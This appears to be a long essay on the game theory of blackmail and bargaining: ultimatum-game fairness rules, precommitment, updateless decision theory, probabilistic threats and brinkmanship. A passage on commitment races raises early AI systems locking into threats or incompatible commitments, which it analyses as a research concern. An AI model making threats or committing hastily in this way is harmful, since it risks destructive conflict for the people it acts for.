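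Whether the responder is extorting you under Armstrong's conditions depends on the baseline. If the baseline is an even split, offering $5 costs you nothing you were entitled to, so the responder isn't extorting anything. If the baseline is that you keep $9, the responder is risking $1 to gain $4. The threshold is then 1/5, so you should offer $5 slightly less than a fifth of the time. Each player can sincerely see the other as the one making threats, and each can use the same formula to work out how often to give in.

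One commenter replied that if every possible refusal is a threat, the only players are those who accept everything and those who make threats. The commenter said that negotiators need a word for making one's answer depend on the offer, and that a responder who sometimes accepts is at least not destroying value out of spite. The post's author agreed that rejecting some offers was sensible, but still wanted to know why it didn't count as a threat. Another commenter thought the difference depended on what the wider culture considers legitimate, so warning a burglar that you will call the police is not a threat in the relevant sense. Others said that fairness has to come from outside game theory. If two people are dividing apples, one can claim to value each apple twice as much, and the numbers don't determine whether that should earn a larger share.

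Another, more direct answer was that the maxim is too broad. Making a threat is sometimes the best move, and so is occasionally giving in to one, as long as the other side would have done better not to make it. This answer fits the mathematics best, because a target that pays rarely enough gives in to some threats without making them profitable. The word "threat" can then keep its ordinary meaning, although the players still need a baseline to know what would have been profitable.

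Another objection was that none of this applies when you deal with a stranger who knows nothing about you. If nobody could have predicted your response, rejecting $2 just costs you $2. The author answered that the people in *planecrash* follow the rule without being perfect predictors. That is true, but they all know that everyone around them follows it, and most people facing a low offer can't assume that.

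Armstrong argues in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* that unfair bargainers are easier to resist than extorters. An extorter with twenty victims can benefit from punishing one who refuses, because the punishment frightens the other nineteen. A bargainer with twenty partners who wrecks one deal after failing to get an unfair share mainly teaches the other nineteen to avoid doing business with them. Reputation affects the threshold by reducing what the extorter loses from a refusal and increasing what the hard bargainer loses, so a responder can usually accept unfair offers more often than a target can pay blackmailers. One exception, raised in the comments, is a buyer as powerful as Walmart, whose suppliers may have to deal with it whatever its reputation. Armstrong considered this case closer to extortion.

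### When a refusal isn't final

The ultimatum game ends after one offer, but most negotiations don't. Suppose a proposer starts at $1 and raises the offer by $1 after each rejection, and the responder applies the rule separately every time. They will always reach a deal by the time the offer is $5, and the proposer gets about $8.33 on average. The responder gets about $1.67, a third of a fair share, even though each acceptance probability would have kept the proposer from gaining by an unfair offer if that offer had been final.

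A reader who noticed the problem suggested refusing all further unfair offers after the first rejection. But Samin showed that the proposer can then first offer $1, which the responder accepts about half the time, and offer $5 if that fails. This gives the proposer about $7 on average. A proposer who can still get a fair deal after a rejection loses nothing by asking for more, so the threshold for the first offer is zero.

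Samin therefore recommends rejecting every early offer, bargaining until the other side makes its best one, and only then using the coin. It is hard to know when that point has come. The same reader pointed out that a seller might return with a better offer for an honest reason, such as learning that other buyers would pay less than expected. Refusing to reopen talks would lose the responder some good deals, but always reopening them would give sellers a reason to hold back their best offer. Neither Samin nor the reader found a rule that avoids both problems.

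Other trading partners cause a similar problem. Yudkowsky's 2013 post warns that a buyer who gets only half of an order on unfair terms may buy the other half from another seller on the same terms. The first seller therefore has to consider the buyer's alternatives when working out whether the unfair deal leaves the buyer worse off than a fair one.

### Ideas of fairness that never adjust

Another of Samin's critics thought the rule could destroy a lot of value if people never changed their ideas of fairness. In the ultimatum game, small disagreements destroy little value, since a responder who thinks $5 is fair still accepts an offer of $4.50 about 91% of the time. But if both players think they deserve $7, the proposer offers $3 and the responder accepts only about 43% of the time. If both think they deserve $9, the figure is 11%. The critic argued that in the real world, where people bargain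 over far more complicated things than a sum of money, the result could be almost as bad as never giving in.

A responder can keep a contract's complexity from multiplying the losses by judging the contract as a whole. If a contract has ten clauses, each as lopsided as a split of $6 and $4, a responder who randomizes separately on each clause and signs only if all ten are accepted will sign about 16% of the time, compared with about 83% for one who judges the whole contract. But judging the whole contract doesn't help if the two sides value the clauses so differently that each thinks it is making all the concessions.

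The obvious remedy is to adjust one's idea of fairness after too many rejections, as the children in *planecrash* do when they converge on a shared standard. The critic rightly doubted that this was safe. Under Yudkowsky's formula, a proposer who keeps offering $4 loses only about a cent each time, and if the responder comes to see $4 as fair, the proposer gains a dollar in every later round. Samin replied that children may adjust because they are still learning how much effort different tasks take for different people. He thought adults dealing with truly alien agents probably should not adjust, and certainly not toward a standard that favors one side.

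His reply protects the responder from exploitation, but he accepts the losses the critic was worried about. Armstrong had pointed out in the comments on the 2013 post that each side can offer to move its idea of fairness toward the middle if the other does the same. Two players who each think they deserve $7 average about $3 and $1.29 under the rule. If both lower their claims to $6, they both do better, averaging about $4 and $2.67. But Armstrong added that either player can use blackmail in this new negotiation too, for instance by refusing to move unless the other moves further.

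## What if the blackmailer commits first?

In an imaginary city, nobody can break a hypnotic suggestion. Several people are planning to blackmail the newly elected mayor, so he livestreams a session in which a hypnotist plants the suggestion that he will never give in to blackmail. The blackmailers give up, and soon every new mayor undergoes the same hypnosis. Then, on the evening of a later election, the winner receives a video of the local crime boss being hypnotized to blackmail the new mayor even if the mayor can't give in.

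The winner had planned to see the hypnotist on his first day in office. If he goes, the threat will come anyway and he will lose 100. If he cancels, he can pay and lose only 10. The stakes are the same as in any threat against the mayor, but the boss has committed early and can't back out.

The argument for a low probability of paying assumed that the blackmailer sees q before deciding whether to make the threat. The boss tries to reverse this order by committing to a policy first, so that the mayor has to see that policy before deciding what to do.

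### Two sides with the same incentive

Each side does well by fixing a policy that ignores the other's, as long as the other side adapts.

| | Boss adapts to the mayor | Boss threatens regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor refuses regardless | 0 for both | mayor −100, boss −1 |
| Mayor adapts to the boss | unsettled | mayor −10, boss +20 |

The argument for firm refusal covers only the top left cell. A blackmailer can make the same argument for the bottom right one. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2023), DiGiovanni points out that updateless agents still gain by limiting how far their decisions depend on each other's, and that they can end up with incompatible demands.

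Someone who replied to the story about the hypnotized mayor modeled the boss and the mayor as two programs that each output 1 or 0. For the boss, 1 means making the threat, and for the mayor, 1 means paying. These meanings don't affect how the programs run, so a general proof that the target can always protect itself would also prove, with the labels swapped, that the blackmailer can always get paid.

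That argument rules out a solution from logic alone, but the payoffs can still favor one side. The boss gains on average by committing if he thinks there is more than a 1 in 21 chance that the mayor will adapt. The mayor should refuse to pay only if he thinks there is less than a 10% chance that the boss is committed. If each puts the chance at one half, the boss commits and the mayor pays. In mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer would have to be more than 99.9% sure that the target will adapt before committing, and the target would have to be just as sure that the blackmailer will adapt before refusing to pay. If both were less sure than that, both would adapt.

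DiGiovanni also warns that conflict can happen even when everyone loses by it. Before the outcome is known, an agent with extreme preferences or beliefs may find the risk worth taking. The boss has so little to lose that even a modest hope of payment is enough to justify the risk.

### Who treats whom as fixed

Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation*, which presents a model by Yudkowsky, explains what the blackmailer needs to win. The blackmailer, a baron, considers four tactics. He could tell everyone about the affair whatever the countess does, keep quiet whatever she does, tell only if she pays, or tell only if she doesn't pay. For each tactic, he supposes that she knows about it and makes her best reply. She pays only in response to the last, so he chooses it.

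This works because she treats his tactic as fixed, while he treats her reply as depending on him. Armstrong calls the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". Two agents can't both have this advantage over each other, since each would have to treat the other's decision as fixed while also expecting the other to adapt. But a third party can have it over the baron. For example, the countess's brother, an archduke, might announce that he will shoot the baron if the baron blackmails her. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has the same advantage over the person choosing boxes.

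If both sides try to adapt to each other, they may never reach a decision. Suppose the boss's program runs the mayor's and makes a threat if the mayor's program pays. The mayor's program runs the boss's and pays if the boss's program would make the threat. Each program has to finish running the other before it can decide, so neither finishes.

Randomness can stop the regress without resolving the dispute. Suppose each time the boss's program runs, it has a 1% chance of making the threat without checking the mayor's program, and the mayor's has a 1% chance of refusing without checking the boss's. Every chain of simulations then eventually ends. But it is almost equally likely to end with either program, so the boss makes the threat about half the time, and the mayor pays in about half of those cases. The mayor loses about 28 on average, which is worse than always paying.

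### Does it matter who was first?

The commenters on Armstrong's post who argued about whether anyone can precommit "first" eventually came close to agreeing. One of them explained that a commitment's effect depends on whether the other side learns of it while still willing to make an exception "in just this one case", not on when the commitment was made. An agent that would never make such an exception is in the same position as one that committed before anyone else. For example, this commenter would hand over the $100 in counterfactual mugging even if the coin had landed a thousand years earlier.

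On this view, the new mayor only needs a policy that covers videos of hypnotized crime bosses, and doesn't have to reach the hypnotist before the boss does. The boss would have no reason to make the video if he could foresee that it would not change the mayor's answer.

But the boss can reason in the same way. He might act as if he had always been committed to ignoring mayors who ignore his videos, and the mayor might act as if he had always been committed to ignoring that commitment. The rule "Do what you would have precommitted to do" doesn't determine where this should stop.

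A commitment can't influence someone who doesn't know about it, so a driver in a game of Chicken who wears a blindfold can defeat an opponent who throws away the steering wheel. Similarly, someone suggested that future mayors should resolve never to open a video from a crime boss. This would protect them from bosses who expect them to keep that resolution, but a boss who has already undergone hypnosis will make the threat whether or not anyone has watched the video.

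### Treating a stone like any other blackmailer

Samin proposes paying a stubborn blackmailer with the same probability as any other. He imagines a player who is just a stone with the word "Threat" written on it. The stone doesn't respond to what the target does, but if the target gave in to stones more often than to other players, others would gain by turning themselves into stones.

The next table shows what happens when a blackmailer makes the threat regardless and carries it out if the target refuses.

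| Response to a stubborn blackmailer | Target's average loss | Blackmailer's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Countess always pays | 10 | +10 |
| Countess pays 90% of the time | 19 | −1 |
| Countess never pays | 100 | −100 |
| Mayor always pays | 10 | +20 |
| Mayor pays 4% of the time | 96.4 | −0.16 |
| Mayor never pays | 100 | −1 |

A baron who expects the countess to pay every stone gains 10 by becoming one. If he expects her to toss her usual coin, becoming a stone loses him 1 on average, so he would do better to leave her alone. By tossing the coin, she loses 9 more for each stone she meets than she would by always paying, but she protects herself from barons who have not yet decided whether to become stones.

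One of Samin's readers had objected that a rock with "$9" painted on it does better in the ultimatum game than a sophisticated player, who will accept the remaining $1 because the rock's demand can't change. Deciding by coin flip whether to accept removes that advantage, because the rock then gets slightly less on average than it would from an even split.

Yudkowsky concludes from such examples that players race to commit themselves only if they expect others to respond foolishly to an apparent commitment. The rule for unfair offers makes it unprofitable to demand $6 of the $10, and demanding it earlier doesn't change that.

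The mayor gets much less from this policy than the countess does. If he treats the boss like any other blackmailer, he is almost certain to refuse and lose 100. Blackmailing him loses the boss only a fraction of a point on average, so a little pride or a small error about the mayor's odds of paying would be enough to make the boss go ahead.

### Natural boulders

Another of Samin's readers asked what the policy implies for a driver who sees a boulder rolling toward the car. The driver should swerve, and should do the same for an animal that can't predict what drivers do. But if people swerve for things that can't predict them, blackmailers have a reason to seem unable to predict their targets, or to avoid thinking about them at all.

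Samin replied that the target should consider how the boulder came to be there. If nobody influenced its path, the target should swerve, because swerving doesn't encourage anyone. If somebody became a boulder because they expected targets to give in, the target should treat the boulder as a threat. The same applies to go-betweens. A company might handle complaints through employees who can't change its terms and whose jobs depend on sending customers away with nothing. Although these employees can't respond to a customer's policy, the company that chose to use them can.

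The target therefore needs to know why a blackmailer is stubborn, and natural and manufactured boulders may look the same. How it should respond then depends on how many blackmailers could manufacture their stubbornness. Suppose that 5% of barons are naturally unresponsive, and that a share s of the others could make themselves look exactly the same if that paid. If the countess pays every baron who looks unresponsive, those others will join in, and her average loss is

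10(0.05 + 0.95s).

If she pays them all just under 90.9% of the time, only the natural ones threaten her, and she loses about 0.9. Treating everyone alike is therefore better if s is above about 4%. The mayor's coin is much weaker, so s would have to be above about 45%. Samin's advice therefore suits the countess unless very few responsive blackmailers could pass for unresponsive ones. The mayor should give in to blackmailers who look unresponsive unless nearly half of the responsive ones could pass for them.

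### Expecting stubbornness

An updateless target acts on its prior, which may be pessimistic. If the countess believes that more than 55% of barons are unresponsive, or the mayor believes that more than 10.4% of his blackmailers are, the best policy under UDT is to pay everybody.

This belief can make itself true. Being stubborn becomes profitable if most targets expect stubborn blackmailers and pay them, but few people will gain by it if most targets expect responsive blackmailers and deter them.

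A coin set close to the threshold is vulnerable to the first of these patterns. Suppose most countesses pay 90% of the time, the rest are pessimists who always pay, and the barons can't tell them apart. Blackmailing every countess becomes profitable once pessimists make up more than about 9% of them. If the others paid only half the time, the pessimists would have to exceed about 82%, and if the others never paid, about 91%. A countess can't control what the others believe, which is another reason to keep her probability of paying some margin below q*.

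A commenter connected with the Center on Long-Term Risk told Samin that updatelessness and his rule might not prevent threats, because blackmailers have the same incentive as targets to ignore the other side. The commenter thought targets might still have an advantage, such as their ability to cooperate with one another, but that other differences might favor blackmailers. The threshold formula is one way to tell which side has the advantage. The mayor's blackmailer risks little by being stubborn, while the one in mechanical blackmail risks a great deal.

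### Commitment races

If committing early is an advantage, both sides may commit before they have thought enough. Macé and colleagues discuss this "commitment race" because they worry that early artificial intelligence systems might end up in one. Agents want to understand their situation before committing, but also want to commit while others can still adapt. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both drivers do it at once, they crash.

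The race can be disastrous even if everybody commits only to resisting bullies. Two agents might each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but measure fairness differently. One might use the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, and the other the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same proportion of its largest possible gain. If they later meet, each will see the demand the other considers fair as bullying, and neither will be able to back down because both have already committed.

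Agents may not be able to avoid this by making conditional commitments, with exceptions for cases they haven't thought of. Working out the exceptions takes time, and it can expose an agent to the kind of influence it wanted to avoid. While drawing up the list, the mayor might realize that the crime boss will make the threat whatever the mayor does, and add an exception for crime bosses, as the boss is counting on him to do.

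There is a general conflict here between learning and being hard to influence. Finding out what an opponent will do usually helps an agent choose well, but an opponent who expects the agent to find out can exploit its response. Even thinking carefully about the opponent may make the agent exploitable, because a good enough guess can influence it in the same way as an observation. An agent afraid of being exploited might therefore commit after a few seconds' thought, based on beliefs it would soon have abandoned.

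Yudkowsky says an updateless agent never has to fear information, because it can learn anything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. This is right if the earlier self has already worked out the best response to everything the agent might learn. But real agents have limited time to think, and someone has to decide when a policy has had enough thought to be worth following. The crime boss's video is effective because the mayor had never considered it.

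Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, is less confident than Yudkowsky that there is a good solution even in theory. He has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and he does not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer to the $6 demand into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky has agreed that the structural problem remains. He said he was describing properties a solution should have, and did not claim he could derive one.

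One proposal treats the choice of a decision theory as a move in the game. If Alice adopts a theory that has her give in whenever she works out that Bob never will, Bob does best to adopt one that has him never give in, and to make this as obvious as he can. Alice could instead adopt a theory under which Bob does best if his theory visibly has him do his part in an outcome she considers fair. Bob then has a reason to cooperate and to be easy to understand. The target's coin works the same way, since a blackmailer does best by visibly leaving the target alone. But Bob can design his own theory around a different idea of fairness, and the proposal doesn't specify whose idea they should use.

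Other proposals accept that demands will sometimes clash and try to reduce the damage when they do. DiGiovanni considers them promising but says they have problems with incentives and credibility. For instance, the mayor and the boss might agree that if the mayor refuses to pay, the boss will publish only a minor secret. Both would then lose less from a refusal, but the mayor would have less reason to pay and the boss less reason to avoid making threats.

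### Threats carried out by chance

A blackmailer acting alone can also reduce its expected loss from a failed threat by letting a coin decide whether to carry it out. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) observes that someone who makes a threat loses something when it fails, while someone who makes a promise loses something when it succeeds. A threat that was certain to work would not need to be limited, but the target may not understand it, have different preferences from those the threatener expected, or be unable to comply. Someone who would prefer to threaten with tear gas but has only a grenade can make a smaller threat by announcing a small chance that the grenade will go off.

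In Schelling's model, the threat fails with some fixed probability however severe it is. The threatener should then choose the smallest chance of punishment that still makes the other side comply. If f is again the probability that the blackmailer carries out a refused threat, a target that decides after receiving the threat pays when fh is greater than r, or

f > r/h.

Schelling writes this minimum as 1/(1 + X), where 1 is what the other side gains, compared with complying, if it defies the threat and escapes punishment, and X is what it loses if it is punished. A blackmail target would gain r or lose h − r, so X is (h − r)/r and the minimum is r/h.

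In mechanical blackmail, r/h is 0.1%. The blackmailer's program could therefore draw a random number after the deadline and publish the information after only slightly more than one in a thousand refusals. The target would still do better to pay $1,000 than to take that chance of losing $1,000,000. The next table does the same for all three blackmailers. The figures are original calculations, not Schelling's, and use f = r/h, although the blackmailer needs f to be slightly higher.

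| Blackmailer | Chance of carrying out a refused threat (f) | Average loss from a refusal, certain threat | Average loss from a refusal, reduced threat | Threshold (q*), certain threat | Threshold (q*), reduced threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor's | 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Baron | 10% | 100 | 10 | 90.9% | 50% |
| Mechanical | 0.1% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | 99.9% | 50% |

The last two thresholds both fall to 50% because the target loses as much from a payment as the blackmailer gains, and publication hurts both equally. Once the blackmailer reduces the threat until the target loses no more by refusing than by paying, the blackmailer also loses no more from a refusal than it would gain from a payment.

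The reduced threat is much safer for the blackmailer. With the original program, mechanical blackmail is profitable only if fewer than one threat in a thousand fails, but with the random number it is profitable even if almost half of them fail.

It also leaves the target with almost nothing to gain by mixing. Any stray letter costs about $1,000 on average whether the target pays or refuses. If e is 0.09%, the target's average loss is about 90 cents for every paying probability below 50%. The coin reduced the loss from $900 to $1.80 when the threat was certain to be carried out, but under the reduced threat the target may as well refuse every time, which is simpler and easier for others to verify.

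However, a blackmailer who rarely publishes can profit from a target that keeps using its old coin. If the target pays nine times in ten, a blackmailer who always publishes after a refusal loses $99,100 on average, but one who publishes after only one refusal in a thousand makes an average profit of $800. So the target needs to know f before it can choose q, just as it needs a separate paying probability for each demand. If the blackmailer claims that publication is certain but has secretly set the program to one in a thousand, a target that believes the claim will pay too often.

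The blackmailer must also convince the target that the chance is real. Schelling points out that someone who says they "may" act seems to have kept the power to decide, and that backing down confirms this suspicion. The final decision therefore has to be partly out of the threatener's control. If a random device determines the outcome and the target is spared, the threat remains as credible as before. Schelling compares this to Russian roulette, where surviving one round is no reason to think the game is safe. The program in mechanical blackmail could make the threat credible in this way if the target can inspect it and the blackmailer can't stop it.

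Schelling's second reason for reducing a threat is that it may be carried out by accident. A dog that bites trespassers may also bite passers-by, and the more readily it bites trespassers, the more often it will bite passers-by. Suppose that a fault makes the blackmailer's program publish after a payment 1% as often as it publishes after a refusal. If it always publishes after a refusal, the blackmailer loses about $9,000 per letter on average, even if every target pays. If it publishes after one refusal in a thousand, the fault costs only about $10 per letter on average, leaving a profit of about $990.

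### Brinkmanship

So far, the blackmailer has been able to commit to carrying out its threat, either certainly or with some probability. A blackmailer that can't commit has a different reason to use small risks. In Schwarz and Sonin's model, if war would leave an aggressor worse off and all-out war is its only threat, it can extract nothing from a weaker country, because it wouldn't attack after a refusal. But if it can take a visible step that might lead to war, there are equilibria in which it extracts almost everything the weaker country would lose in a war.

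Their historical example is the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who quarrelled with his ambassador and refused to go home. D'Eon had secret letters about Louis XV's preparations to invade Britain. He demanded money and permission to stay in England, but the French government didn't take him seriously because publishing the letters would have made him hated in both countries. He then published a pamphlet with a few small extracts and vague hints about the rest. Each hint increased the risk that the English would find out about the letters and steal them. France let him stay and gave him an allowance.

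The countess and the baron show why this works. Suppose he asks for 5 a year, both of them value each year's payment at 90% of the one before, and each would lose 100 if the affair were exposed. If she stops paying and he exposes it, he loses 100 and gains nothing, so he has no reason to do it. Now suppose he can take a one in five risk of exposure, perhaps by leaving a letter where a servant might read it. If the affair stays secret, she starts paying again the next year, which is worth 45 to him. On average he loses 20 from the risk and gains 36 from the payments. If he did nothing, she would conclude that he never will, and would stop paying for good. He therefore takes the risk, and since she can foresee this, she keeps paying. Her payments cost her 50 in all, while she would lose 56 on average by missing one.

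Schwarz and Sonin note that the game has many equilibria. In one, the countess never pays and the baron never takes the risk, because he knows it wouldn't change her mind. If the countess can commit herself, she can choose this equilibrium, but she then loses an average of 20 each time a stubborn baron takes the risk anyway.

She could also use a coin to decide whether to resume payments. He takes the loss from this threat before he knows her answer, so the usual formula for q* doesn't apply. If she resumes with probability q, he gains 36q on average and loses 20, so taking the risk is unprofitable if q is below 20/36, or about 56%. She would have to toss again after each new risk he took, and if the toss came up "refuse", she would have to let him decide whether to take another risk.
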